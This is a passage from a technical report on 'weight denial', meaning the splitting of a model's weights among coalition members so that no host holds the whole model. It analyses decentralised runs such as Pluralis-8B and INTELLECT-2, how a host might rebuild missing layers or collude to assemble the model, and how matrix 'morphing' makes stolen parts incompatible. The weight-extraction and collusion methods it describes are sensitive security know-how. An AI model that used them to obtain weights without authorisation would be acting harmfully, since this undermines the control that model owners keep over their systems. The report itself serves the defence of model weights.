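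Like INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B gives every participant a full replica of the model, so it does not provide weight denial. Its success makes weight denial harder to choose, because a group willing to share replicas can now train a fairly large model over ordinary connections with little loss of speed. Keeping the complete weights from each host means giving up a method with a good record for one with a much shorter record.

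### Runs that divided the model

Pluralis has split models into pipeline stages in three public runs. Each volunteer's machine held one stage, and several machines held copies of the same stage. Subspace Networks compressed the activations between stages about a hundredfold.

The first run, Node0-7.5B, took place in September 2025. Snewin reports that it lasted over three weeks, with 303 active participants and more than 1,700 consumer-grade chips around the world, many on connections slower than 0.1 Gb/s. The model trained on about 36 billion tokens, or about five per weight, a quarter of the usual 20. Its loss fell to 2.75 and followed that of a centralised run. The main difficulty was keeping the copies of each stage the same. In some rounds, a machine managed to average its updates with only a tenth of its peers.

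Pluralis-8B was a much longer run on a rebuilt system called Agora. According to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, it lasted 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026, and processed 500 billion tokens. (The company's documentation gives 531.8 billion.) The model had 8.6 billion weights in seven stages:

- The first stage had the table that turns tokens into activations and six layers.
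- Each of the five middle stages had four layers.
- The last stage had six layers and the matrix that turns activations into predictions.

The Pluralis-8B run used 330 volunteer machines in total, with about 60 connected at any time. Each needed a download speed of at least 0.2 Gb/s and a latency of no more than 80 milliseconds. The median latency was 28 milliseconds. If these latencies are for round trips to Pluralis's own machines, as the tests behind the limit suggest, at least half of the volunteer machines were closer to Pluralis's machines than London is to New York. The run would then be weaker evidence than INTELLECT-1 about training across oceans.

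The newest run on the company's list is Pluralis-13B, from September 2026. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes it as a systems test of 62.4 billion tokens. The main change from the earlier runs is that machines send activations directly to one another rather than through central programs called trainers. The short description does not give the number or location of the machines, the run's efficiency, the model's quality or who held which stages.

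### Who held the stages of Pluralis-8B

Avraham and colleagues claim that in Agora "no single party ever possesses the full weights". For Pluralis-8B, this is correct if "party" means an individual machine. Each machine that held weights held those of exactly one stage, and the trainers, which knew the layout of the whole pipeline, held none.

Applied to parties, it is wrong, as the same paper's account of the run makes clear. For the first 5,000 of 60,000 steps, Pluralis ran every stage alone, on eight machines each. After it let volunteers in, the machines were divided as follows:

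| Stage | Machines run by Pluralis | Machines run by volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | None |
| Each of the five middle stages | 4 | About 11 |
| Last | 16 | None |

Pluralis therefore had all seven stages throughout the run. Because the definition used here counts all of one operator's machines together, the run did not have weight denial, and its coalition threshold was one. If Pluralis rented all its machines from a single cloud company, that company also had physical access to every stage.

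Pluralis could have collected the full weights through the run's normal operation. Its machines saved checkpoints every 500 steps, and volunteers downloaded the state of their stage from the company's cloud storage. Its machines also did all the averaging for the middle stages, so they regularly received the volunteers' versions of the weights. It is unclear whether Pluralis has assembled the finished model into one file or released it. For the earlier Node0 run, Snewin wrote that the team wanted to move checkpoints into ordinary training software for evaluation and further training, which normally requires combining the stages.

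The company also supplied most of the computing power, at least for part of the run. A copy of the public dashboard from May 2026, published by Pluralis, shows the company supplying 92% and volunteers 8%, but it isn't typical because it dates from about when volunteers were first admitted. Between steps 20,000 and 30,000, the participating chips had a combined peak speed of 39,749 teraflops (trillions of operations per second). If Pluralis's machines in the middle stages were as fast as those in the first and last, the company supplied about 56% of that. But its share of computing power matters less than its share of the stages, because with one machine in each stage, Pluralis would have had the whole model while doing only a small part of the work.

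The volunteers, however, could not have assembled the complete model, even by pooling all their weights. Only Pluralis had the first and last stages, which contained 12 of the 32 layers and both tables for converting between tokens and activations. A single volunteer may have been able to collect more than one middle stage, because machines joined more than once from 106 of the 208 internet addresses, and a central program assigned each arrival to whichever stage was short of machines.

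Agora thus protected the operator's model from its volunteers. This may be useful for Pluralis's business, but a coalition of states needs the model protected from every member, including the one that runs the system. Avraham and colleagues concede that the run "was not decentralized" and needed specific machines belonging to Pluralis.

There is no obvious technical reason why the company had to hold every stage. It could have removed its machines from one middle stage and relied on volunteers there, but it preferred not to because about 17 of the volunteers' 60 machines left on a typical day. Data centres under contract would be far more dependable, so a coalition could give each member a different stage. It would still have to decide who controls the program that assigns stages, because whoever does could collect the model by moving machines between stages. Another part of Agora records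 which machines are present over time and checks that each is serving its assigned stage, so members might be able to use those records to audit the assignment.

Elsewhere, Pluralis says it aims to design training that can continue if a government cancels cloud contracts at short notice. Pluralis-8B would not have met this aim, since its first and last stages ran only on cloud machines. States may not want a system that does meet it. If one purpose of splitting the weights is to let each member stop the project, a system that can continue without any one member defeats that purpose.

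### Efficiency and quality

Pluralis-8B processed about 170,000 tokens per second. To judge its efficiency, Avraham and colleagues divided this speed by the combined peak speed of the chips and got 4.2 tokens per trillion operations. A conventional H100 cluster training a similar model reached 6.74, according to the dashboard, so the split run was about 63% as efficient.

INTELLECT-1 lost only 17% in its global configuration, but splitting the model doesn't fully explain the gap between it and Pluralis-8B. Pluralis-8B relied heavily on consumer chips of several types. Pluralis also put more machines in the middle stages than it needed, so that machines leaving would not slow the pipeline, and chips in those stages were busy less than half the time on average.

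Communication wasn't usually the bottleneck. In the middle stages, a machine typically waited 139 milliseconds for a piece of work and spent 276 milliseconds processing it, and much of the wait could overlap with other work. But for fast chips with slow connections, the wait was 1.5 to 1.9 times as long as the processing. With hundredfold compression, internet connections can support a pipeline for a model of this size, at least at these distances. This is the run's most important result for weight denial, and it does not depend on who owned the machines.

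Training also survived heavy turnover, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures. Around step 40,000, many volunteers left at once. The loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention, whereas INTELLECT-1's team had gone back to a checkpoint after losing a third of its machines. Pluralis had the advantage of running four of its own machines in every middle stage, which kept the pipeline complete when volunteers left. Those machines also gave the company all the weights.

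The evidence on quality is less complete. The training loss ended at 2.41. Avraham and colleagues compare this with a run on a dedicated cluster, which had a slightly lower loss until they stopped it after 27,000 steps. That run used the same compressed model design and the same sparse averaging between copies, so the small gap measures the harm from unreliable machines and partial averaging but not from compression. Compression is the more serious worry, because Obeidi and colleagues found that 96-fold compression raised the loss of a smaller model by 8%.

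The model might also have reached a lower loss with a shorter learning-rate schedule. Developers usually reduce the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, almost to zero by the end of training. Pluralis planned its schedule for 154,900 steps, enough for about 1.3 trillion tokens, but ended the run after 60,000 steps, when the learning rate was still about 63% of its peak. A model stopped this early usually has a higher loss than one that completes a schedule planned for the same number of tokens.

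### The gap to frontier training

All these runs are small compared with the training of leading models. The table uses Epoch AI's figure for INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis's own measurement for Pluralis-8B. The figures for the other decentralised runs are estimates based on an assumed six operations per weight for each token.

Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained in 2024, is the point of comparison. Avraham and colleagues mention that Meta used 16,384 H100s during one 54-day period of the training. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, the chips would have done about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in that time.

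| Run | Weights | Tokens | Operations | Llama 3 405B used | Held by each participating machine or group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 60 times as many | Replica |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 500 times as many | Replica |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | 1,000 times as many | One stage (but Pluralis had all seven) |
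| Pluralis-13B | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | 6,000 times as many | One stage |
| Node0-7.5B | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 18,000 times as many | One stage |

Llama 3 is two years old, so the gap to today's leading models is probably even wider. The chips used for Pluralis-8B had a combined peak speed equal to only about 40 H100s.

The gap in network traffic is as large. In the Pluralis-8B run, neighboring stages exchanged about 0.28 Gb/s in each direction (170,000 tokens per second, with about 51 numbers per token and 32 bits per number), divided among about 15 machines per middle stage. A run of DeepSeek-V3's size would need about 12 times as much traffic with similar compression and 16 bits per number, and more than 1,000 times as much without compression. The Pluralis-8B run cannot show whether a long link between two sites would carry that much traffic for months,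 or whether a much larger model would learn well from such compressed activations.

Larger pipelines have run over long-distance fibre, but in China Telecom's tests, one company controlled the sites and the fibre was at most 500 kilometres long. None of the runs described here combined a large model, pipeline stages separated by an ocean, and hosts that each held only part of the weights.

A smaller experiment could close part of this gap. Four data centres on different continents, each with a different host, could train a model like Pluralis-8B, with one stage at each site. At the same speed as Pluralis-8B, sending uncompressed 16-bit activations would take about 14 Gb/s across each border, a small fraction of the capacity of one leased wavelength. Ten H100s per site would be enough if they were used as efficiently as the chips in Pluralis-8B.

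## Whether a site could rebuild the model from its part

If four sites each hold only one stage of a model, any of them could still try to train replacements for the other three. How well the split protects the model therefore depends on how much computation a site saves by starting with its own stage instead of training a whole model from scratch.

### The compute ratio

Long and colleagues measure this saving with the ratio r = C(M′)/C(M), the computation an attacker needs to produce an equivalent model divided by the computation used to train the original. A model is equivalent if its score on a chosen test is within a chosen tolerance of the original's, such as half a point of perplexity.

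If the attacker copies all the weights, r is close to zero. If its shard is useless and it has to train a new model from scratch, r is 1. In 2024, Long wanted extraction to cost more than training, so that nobody would gain by attempting it. According to the later paper, a ratio above 0.1 would very likely be enough to keep a large model out of reach of individual attackers and small coalitions.

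That judgement does not carry over to states, because a host with a quarter of a run's chips can easily do a tenth of the work. If n equal sites train a model in D days, k of them working together on a copy would need about

D × n × r / k

days with the same chips. For a 60-day run at four sites, one host would need 240 days at r = 1, 144 days at r = 0.6 and 24 days at r = 0.1. It could shorten these times with chips from elsewhere. Against a state that has the training code and data, splitting the weights buys months of delay, and a low ratio would reduce that to weeks.

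### Missing layers

Research on pruning, which removes layers so that a model takes less compute to run, gives some idea of how well a model works with part of it missing. A transformer can still work without some of its layers because each layer adds its results to its input instead of replacing that input. Removing a layer deletes one term from a long sum, but it also changes the input to every later layer.

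Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of consecutive layers from models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights. They chose the block whose output differed least from its input, cut it out, joined the remaining layers and "healed" the model with a little training. As they removed more layers, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, stayed almost level at first and then fell abruptly to that of random guessing. The fall came after removing about 45 to 55% of the layers from Llama 2 models, 35% from Mistral 7B, 25% from Phi-2 and 20% from Qwen models.

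The healing used at most 328 million tokens, about one six-thousandth of the two trillion on which Meta trained Llama 2. Measured by MMLU, the ratio for a host missing a third of Llama-2-70B could be almost zero. But scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, dropped as soon as any layers were missing, so the ratio can differ greatly between abilities.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's layers and then fine-tuned it. The model reached about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tests that require writing out a solution or a program. Training directly on GSM8K's practice problems raised a pruned Llama model's score from 0.9% to 51.5%, still well below the intact model's 79.3%.

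They also examined Minitron, a published version of Llama-3.1-8B with half of its layers removed. After removing the layers, its developers trained it on about 94 billion tokens, with the intact model as its teacher. After further fine-tuning, it kept 49% of the original's GSM8K score and 34% of its score on a coding test. It had not recovered even the ability to do simple sums such as (7 + 5) − 6. However, Minitron's developers reported better results after more training on selected mathematics and code.

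A host could also use its layers as the start of a smaller model. *When Attention Collapses* (2024) describes a method that starts with 12 layers from a trained 24-layer GPT-2 and adds more until the smaller model matches the original's loss, which happened at 16 layers. The 16-layer model trained for as many steps as the original, but each step takes roughly two-thirds as much compute, so training it would take about two-thirds of the original's compute, counting only the final training run. GPT-2 is too small and too old for this result to be strong evidence about frontier models.

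The most obvious approach is to keep the held layers fixed and train new ones to fill the gap. Long and colleagues mention this possibility but do not measure how much computation it would take. The reduction in computation per token is easy to estimate, however. Training a layer involves three roughly equal amounts of computation, for the forward calculation, the gradient for its input and the gradient for its weights. A fixed layer does not need the gradient for its weights, and it does not need the gradient for its input either if all the new layers come after it. A host that lacks only the last quarter of the layers would therefore need about half the normal computation per token, and a host that lacks only the first quarter would need about three-quarters.

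The ratio r is this fraction multiplied by the share of the original training tokens that the host needs. If a tenth of the tokens were enough, r would be 0.05 to 0.075. Nobody has published how many tokens are needed for a large model, and the share could be much higher or lower than a tenth.

In a run with four equal stages, one host has a quarter of the layers, two colluding hosts have half and three have three-quarters. The table lists the pruning results alongside the time each group would need, after a 60-day run, to train a model from scratch on its own chips.

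| Layers held | Hosts | Days to train from scratch | Results for models with the same share of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1 | 240 | MMLU at the level of guessing in every model Gromov and colleagues tested |
| One half | 2 | 120 | MMLU close to collapse or past it; Minitron kept about half of its GSM8K score |
| Three quarters | 3 | 80 | Llama-3.1-8B kept about 90% on multiple-choice tests and 63% on written solutions |

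Pruning researchers can choose which layers to remove, while a host has only the layers in its stage. The choice matters a great deal. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, found that removing layer 16 alone from OLMo cut its average accuracy on ten tests by 66%. When they chose layers by directly measuring the damage from removing them, Llama-3-8B kept over 75% accuracy on HellaSwag with 22% of its layers gone. Three of the four hosts would lack the final layer, which Gromov and colleagues advise never removing.

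The researchers also had the intact model, and Shrestha and colleagues used its answers as training material. A host might have no such teacher.

In other respects, the tests understate what a host could do. Most of the retraining ran on a single chip, while a state could use thousands. The pruned models were also left with a gap where layers had been removed, which a host would fill with new layers. The percentages in the table are therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for what a determined host could recover. They do suggest that factual knowledge is easier to recover than skill in mathematics and coding, which is reassuring if those skills make a model dangerous.

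### Hidden weights and missing experts

*Taylor Unswift* (2024) tried to recover hidden weights from a model's behaviour. It reset feed-forward weights in Llama-3-8B to random values and trained them to reproduce the intact model's outputs. The retrained model had a perplexity of about 260, compared with 12.7 for the original. This looks good for weight denial, but the attack was a test of the paper's own method of protecting weights, so there was little reason to push it further. The attack also used only the model's final outputs, while a host in a pipeline sees activations as well.

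*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) similarly concludes that, for models with billions of weights, recovering all of them from outside remains impractical but recovering some key components is possible. It adds that the risk is greater in distributed systems, where attackers can reach more of the model.

The pruning studies removed layers, not experts, so they are a poor guide to expert parallelism. A host in an expert-parallel run already has all the shared weights, so it probably starts from a stronger position than a pipeline host and would only have to train new experts to replace the missing ones.

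In FlexOlmo, training each new expert took only a twentieth as many tokens as training the public model, which hints at how much training a rebuild might take. But those experts extended a model that already worked, whereas a host would have to replace experts that the other weights had come to depend on, possibly most of them. A coalition that divides a model by experts should first use a small model to measure how much training a rebuild takes compared with the original training. In modular designs such as DiPaCo, each part works alone, so its holder can use it without rebuilding anything.

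### What activations and outputs reveal

The activations that reach a pipeline host reveal a lot about the text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) cites a proof that, under mild conditions, two different texts never produce the same activations in the usual kind of language model, so someone could in principle recover the exact text. But the paper's recovery method requires the model's weights, which a host without the early layers does not have.

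A host that wants to rebuild the weights has a better chance if it already knows the text. It then has matched examples of what the earlier stages receive and produce, and can train replacements to imitate them. The last host can do this best because the activations it receives show the combined effect of all the stages before it. A host learns less about later stages because only gradients come back from them.

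A coalition could make imitation harder by withholding the training text from hosts that don't need it. That would rule out some compression methods, such as Subspace Networks, in which every site needs the tokens to rebuild the activations.

Anyone who can use the finished model can train another model on its answers, a practice called distillation. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to rewrite a model's written reasoning so that its answers stay correct but an imitator learns less from them. Simply instructing a language model to do the rewriting had a strong effect. This could help against outside users, but the host of the last stage would see the model's predictions before any rewriting. Splitting the weights does not prevent distillation, so a coalition would also have to limit how much each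 member can query the model.

### Making old parts incompatible

A participant who moves between stages, or a thief who steals from one site after another, may eventually collect every layer. Long and colleagues designed Unextractable Protocol Models (UPM) so that parts taken at different times do not work together.

They write each stage, or each smaller block within it, as

g(X) = Φ(XU)V.

U is the first matrix that the input X meets, V is the last matrix before the output, and Φ stands for everything in between. At regular intervals, the site that holds stage i generates a random invertible matrix Q and shares it with the next site. The two sites then change their weights:

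Vᵢ ← VᵢQ and Uᵢ₊₁ ← Q⁻¹Uᵢ₊₁.

Activations crossing the border are multiplied by Q and then by Q⁻¹, which cancel. The model's output therefore doesn't change, but the activations passed between the two sites do. Both sites then delete Q. Long and colleagues call this a morphing step.

In an example with two numbers per token, the sending site's V has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and the receiving site's U has rows (2, 0) and (1, 1).

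1. Before the morph, the sending site multiplies (1, 1) by V and sends (1, 3). The receiving site multiplies that by U and gets (5, 3).
2. The sites choose the Q with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which turns every vector by 90 degrees. Its inverse has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0).
3. The new V has rows (−2, 1) and (−1, 0). The new U has rows (−1, −1) and (2, 0).
4. The sending site now turns (1, 1) into (−3, 1). The receiving site multiplies that by its new U and gets (5, 3), as before.
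5. A thief who combines the new V with the old U gets (−5, 1), which is wrong.

A single morph is not enough, because a host that took part in it knows Q and can reverse it. If the thief has one stage from time t and its neighbour from a later time t′, it needs the product of all the matrices in between:

Q(t+1) × Q(t+2) × … × Q(t′).

Someone who joined at t′ knows only the last of these. UPM therefore makes newcomers wait for two morphs before they receive a stage.

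Transformer layers rescale each token's activations by their overall length, which a general Q would change, so UPM gives each layer an extra matrix for calculating the original length. The direct path that carries a layer's input forward also gets its own matrix, which depends on the morphs at both ends of the layer. A stolen stage therefore has to match the stages on both sides of it.

Long and colleagues calculate that an attacker would need to obtain all S stages within three consecutive rounds. If the attacker controls a fraction p of the machines, each stage has R replicas and the run has T rounds, the probability of success is about

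(T − 2)(3pR)^S.

In the earlier example of p = 0.001, R = 10 and S = 20, an attacker on an unprotected network had a 99.9% chance of success after 1,000 rounds. With UPM, the chance would be less than one in 10²¹ even after a billion rounds.

### Tests of UPM

The main results come from separate tests on different models. To check that morphing leaves a finished model intact, Long and colleagues applied 10,000 morphs to Qwen 2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.2-1B. Perplexity changed by less than 0.01 with 32-bit numbers, but with 16-bit numbers, rounding errors built up until the models became unusable. They solved this by morphing a high-precision copy on disk and making a new 16-bit copy from it each time.

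The matrices in these tests were orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect activations without stretching them. Rounding errors then grow in proportion to the number of morphs. If the matrices stretch some directions more than others, the upper bound on the error grows exponentially with that number.

Long and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of three sizes on 1.9 billion tokens. With orthogonal morphs, the final loss was within 0.01 of the loss from ordinary training. Morphing every 100 steps added 1.6% to training time and less than 1% to memory use.

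The experiments used Muon because UPM does not work with Adam or AdamW. Those optimizers keep an average of each weight's squared gradient, and squaring discards the sign. Gradients of (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have squares of (1, 1), but a 45-degree rotation can put all of the first gradient on one axis and all of the second on the other. The averages are the same in both cases, so the optimizer cannot calculate the new ones after a morph. Developers who use AdamW would have to switch optimizers to use UPM.

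The repair test measured how much an attacker gains from a full set of mismatched parts. Long and colleagues morphed a Llama 3.2-1B model so that no layer fitted the next. Its perplexity rose above 60,000, similar to that of an untrained model. They then trained it on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Reaching a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the computation needed to train a new model to that level, and reaching 17 took about 80%.

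These figures fall short of Long's original aim, but they would still provide useful protection. One host in the four-site example would need 144 days to do 60% of the original work. However, for the weights that Meta released, the test compares repairing the model with training a new one to the same perplexity on FineWeb, a far smaller run than Meta's own. The test doesn't show whether the repaired model regained Meta's other results. If it did, the true ratio would be much lower than 0.6.

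The test also broke every border between layers. Splitting a model among four sites breaks only three, and the layers within each stage still fit together. For the example model, with 10 billion weights and a width of 4,000, the missing matrices at three borders contain 48 million numbers, about 0.5% of the model. Long and colleagues note that the best learning rate for repairing a few borders was close to that for fine-tuning, while for many borders it was close to that for training from scratch. This suggests that a few borders are easier to repair, but the 60% figure should not be applied to a four-site run until someone tests that case, because the paper reports the cost of repair only for many borders.

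All the tests simulated the network on a single machine and did not cover attacks that exploit timing or other side effects of the hardware. An attack in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) almost completely undid a lighter form of disguise for weights in tests on BERT-Base.

### States as holders

UPM is meant for a network of many anonymous participants, most of them honest, in which any attacker controls a small fraction of the machines. A coalition of states would have a few known members with large shares. If four equal sites swapped stages at random, p would be 1/4 and R would be 1. The full version of Long and colleagues' formula,

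1 − (1 − [1 − (1 − p)^(3R)]^S)^(T−2),

then gives a single host an 88% chance of collecting a matching set within 20 rounds. Known sites can avoid this risk without UPM by never swapping stages.

UPM also doesn't protect against collusion. The stages must always fit together for the model to run, so if all four hosts save their stages at the same step, they have a working copy, however often they have morphed the borders. An army or intruder that controls all four sites at once can get a copy the same way. The number of sites needed to rebuild the model still depends on how the layers are divided.

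If only some of the hosts collude, they can still join neighbouring stages that they saved at the same step. This gives them a working half or three-quarters of the model, and they can start training the rest. Three of the four hosts would also have three-quarters of the run's chips. A coalition that fears this could divide the model among more sites, so that any likely group of colluders would be missing more of the layers.

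UPM also cannot force a host to delete the matrices. The host controls its own machines, so it can record every Q that it generates or receives. With a complete record, it can convert parts from either side of its own stage to a common time, no matter when someone took them. Most participants in an open network come and go, which leaves gaps in their records. A state would keep its site in the run from start to finish, so its record could be complete. Confidential hardware might prevent the recording, if the members trusted it.

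Repeated inputs are another weakness. If the same text passes through the pipeline at two different times, an attacker may be able to work out the missing matrix by comparing the activations. Long and colleagues consider this impractical because training data rarely repeats and the network can check for suspicious activations. But developers often test a model on the same fixed text throughout a run. The weights change between tests, which makes the comparison less exact, though less so late in training, when the changes are small. A coalition should use fresh text for each test or keep the test activations away from outsiders.

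UPM would help a coalition most against gradual theft. A spy might copy stage A in March and stage B in June while training continues. Without morphing, the two copies would differ only by three months of training, and further training might repair the mismatch. With morphing, the spy would also need the product of all the matrices used at the border between the stages from March to June. If the hosts had deleted those matrices, the spy would have to work out the product or repair the border by training.

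Seizing the sites one after another is harder to defend against. If a government seizes site A openly, the run stops because the pipeline has lost a stage. The other three sites still hold weights from the last completed step, and those weights match the stage the government took. If nobody changes them, the government can seize site B a year later and the two stages will still fit together.

The remaining hosts would have to act between the first seizure and the next. Site B could multiply its entry matrix by a new random matrix, as in an ordinary morph but without a partner, and the other sites could morph their shared borders. The hosts would also have to delete every copy of the old weights, including backups. Stage A would then no longer fit the other stages, so the coalition could not resume the run with it even if it recovered the site. To keep that option, the members could divide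 the new matrix among themselves with Shamir's method, so that a chosen number of them could restore the border. Long and colleagues did not test such a procedure.

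## Where complete weights reappear: checkpoints, testing, reinforcement learning and use

Even if the weights stay split during every training step, a host could still get all of them between steps or after training ends. Developers normally save a run as one set of files, test the model on a single cluster, and copy it to every machine that serves users. Each of these practices would give some host the complete weights. Most of them are easy to replace, but reinforcement learning is much harder to adapt to split weights because the model has to write long answers to learn from.

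### Starting and saving a run

Each site can generate the random starting weights for its own stage without extra work. In Agora, Avraham and colleagues' system, the first machine in each new stage did this and later machines copied its weights. But when a run starts from an existing model, whoever supplies that model has all of its weights. If the model is public, every host has a working model from the first day, and splitting protects only what the further training adds.

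Each site can also save its own stage. For the example model with 10 billion weights, the 32-bit weights and optimizer state take up 120 GB, so each of four sites would write 30 GB to its own disks and send none of it abroad. The sites must all save at the same step. If site A fails and goes back ten steps, the others must go back too, because their layers have since adapted to a version of A's layers that no longer exists. At 39 seconds per step, as in a run of INTELLECT-1's size, saving every 50 steps limits the loss to about half an hour of training.

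A fire could destroy both a stage and its checkpoints. Host A could keep a second copy in another of its own buildings, so that no other host gets any weights. Or it could encrypt the copy, store it at site B, and divide the key among B, C and D with Shamir's secret sharing. Sending the 30 GB copy would take 24 seconds at 10 Gb/s. But B, C and D could then recover A's stage without A, so three hosts rather than four would be enough to assemble the model.

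### Adding a site

A new site can join safely by holding another copy of an existing stage. Agora shows how to do this without stopping the run. A volunteer's machine downloaded the latest checkpoint for its stage, which was usually out of date by the time it arrived. The machine then caught up in two phases:

1. For 400 steps it received averaged weights from the other machines at its stage but contributed nothing. Those machines averaged a different 5% of the weights every 20 steps, so 400 steps refreshed all of them.
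2. For another 100 steps it processed real data to bring its optimizer state up to date, but its weights still did not count in the average.

At about 50 seconds per step, this took seven hours. Avraham and colleagues saw no significant jumps in the loss when machines finished catching up. Pluralis's own machines at the first and last stages had faster connections and could copy the current state directly from a neighbour, so they skipped both phases. A data centre on leased fibre could do the same.

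Adding a site partway through training to divide the model more finely gives only limited protection. Suppose site D hands five of its ten layers to a new site, E. D can keep a copy, so the original four hosts can still assemble the whole model as it stood at the handover. They would lack only the later training of those five layers. A coalition that wants assembly to require five hosts should therefore start with five.

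### Testing through the pipeline

Many tests need only forward passes. To measure the loss on new text, the sites run the text through the pipeline and the last site reports the loss. A multiple-choice test works the same way, because the last site can compare the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. An exam of 14,000 questions with 1,000 tokens each comes to 14 million tokens, which a pipeline that trains at 276,000 tokens per second could process in under a minute.

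Agora's public dashboard displayed benchmark scores during training. These scores do not show that the model was tested while split, because Pluralis had all seven stages and could have combined them for testing.

Tests that ask for a written solution or a working program take far longer, since the model has to generate text.

### Why generation is slow

During training, the whole text already exists, so all its tokens can pass from one site to the next together. During generation, the model must finish one token before it can start the next. Each token passes through every site in turn, and the last site sends the chosen token back to the first. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) reports that, for a model of n layers and a text of t tokens, the number of communication rounds is proportional to n in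 training and to n × t in generation.

If one circuit of the sites takes 0.3 seconds, an answer of 30,000 tokens takes 9,000 seconds, or 2.5 hours. A circuit time of 0.3 seconds is realistic for sites spread around the world, since light needs 0.2 seconds to travel 40,000 kilometres through fibre. The other rows in the table use Microsoft's round-trip times and assume 0.02 seconds of computing per token.

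| Location of sites | Time per token | Time for 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One data centre | 0.02 s | 10 minutes |
| Southern England and central France | 0.03 s | 16 minutes |
| Eastern United States and southern England | 0.1 s | 49 minutes |
| Around the world | 0.3 s | 2.5 hours |

More bandwidth barely helps, because each token needs only a few kilobytes. Speculative decoding helps more. A small model at the first site predicts the next few tokens, and the full model checks them all in one circuit. If each circuit yields four tokens on average, the 2.5 hours fall to about 38 minutes. The small model can be a public one, which reveals nothing about the split weights.

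The sites can also work on many answers at once. With 4,096 answers in progress and a circuit of 0.3 seconds, they would produce about 13,700 tokens per second in total. This takes a lot of memory, because each site stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens of every unfinished answer to avoid recomputing them. In a model with Pluralis-8B's attention dimensions, this cache would take up about 4 GB for a 30,000-token answer. For 4,096 answers of that length, it would take up 16 TB, or 4 TB at each of four sites, enough to fill the memory of 50 H100s.

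A single data centre that took 0.02 seconds per token could produce the same total with a fifteenth as many answers in progress at once, and so a fifteenth of the cache. Distance between sites therefore slows each answer, but it need not leave the chips idle if the sites have enough memory.

### Measured speeds

Petals, a volunteer network from 2022, was an early system for running large models this way. According to *Petals* (2022), a user's computer finds a chain of servers that together hold all the layers. The user's computer keeps only the tables for converting between tokens and activations. For BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, these tables required at least 12 GB of memory.

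*An Explorative Study on Distributed Computing Techniques in Training and Inference* (2025) reports that Petals runs BLOOM on consumer chips at about one token per second. At that speed, a 30,000-token answer would take more than eight hours. Long and colleagues cite up to six tokens per second for a model with 70 billion weights, and at six the same answer would take about 83 minutes. Petals was meant for people who couldn't fit such models on their own chips. Borzunov and colleagues found it up to ten times as fast as loading the layers one after another from a single computer's ordinary memory or disk.

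Petals was not designed to keep the weights secret, and the models it ran were already public. Its method of recovering from failures would also need changing for a run with weight denial. The user's computer keeps a copy of everything sent to each server, so that a replacement server can rebuild the lost cache. Those copies would give the user matched inputs and outputs for every stage, which are useful for training substitutes for the stages. Each site could instead keep a copy of what it sends to the next one.

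Prime Intellect's later project SYNTHETIC-2 used pipeline parallelism to generate training data on scattered machines, according to Epoch AI. Bulk generation suits a split model better than conversation does, because no user is waiting for each answer. At 0.3 seconds per token, a 500-token reply would take two and a half minutes.

UPM, the method that makes old parts incompatible, adds little to these delays. Long and colleagues estimate that morphing every 30 seconds during use adds 3% to the time, 0.1% to the traffic and 10% to the memory.

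### How INTELLECT-2 distributed its weights

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem during training, a program scores them, and the optimizer makes the better answers more likely. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run that spread this work over the internet. The team further trained QwQ-32B, a public model with 32 billion weights, on mathematics and programming problems.

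One trusted cluster did all the weight updates. Volunteers' machines around the world generated the answers, using about four times as much computation as the updates. For each round, they generated 16 answers to each of 256 problems, or 4,096 in all.

The updated weights reached the volunteers through a system called SHARDCAST:

1. The training cluster cut the new checkpoint into pieces and sent them to a group of relay servers.
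2. Each volunteer's machine downloaded all the pieces, starting before the relays had the complete file.
3. The machine put the pieces together and calculated a checksum, a short code that depends on the whole file. If the checksum didn't match the one from the training cluster, the machine discarded the file and waited for the next version.

The "shards" in the name were only pieces of a download. Every machine that generated answers had to assemble all 62 GB before it could start, and it received a complete new copy after each update it took part in. To prevent attacks and overloading, the relays accepted connections only from registered machines, but a registered volunteer could still keep the file. Like INTELLECT-1, the run therefore had no weight denial, and Prime Intellect again published the final model.

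Sending the weights to all the machines took 14 minutes on average, but the training cluster hardly had to wait because it trained the model on answers that an older version had written, usually two rounds earlier. In a preliminary test on a model with 1.5 billion weights, answers up to four rounds old worked as well as fresh ones.

The finished model improved only slightly on QwQ-32B. Its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 76.6 to 78.8, but its score on an instruction-following test fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that QwQ-32B had already had extensive reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement.

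INTELLECT-2's method matters more to a coalition than its scores. It handled long internet delays as DiLoCo does, by giving each machine the whole model. Each machine could then generate an answer without communicating with the others. Most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating answers, so a developer has a strong incentive to distribute complete copies of the model widely.

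### Reinforcement learning on a split model

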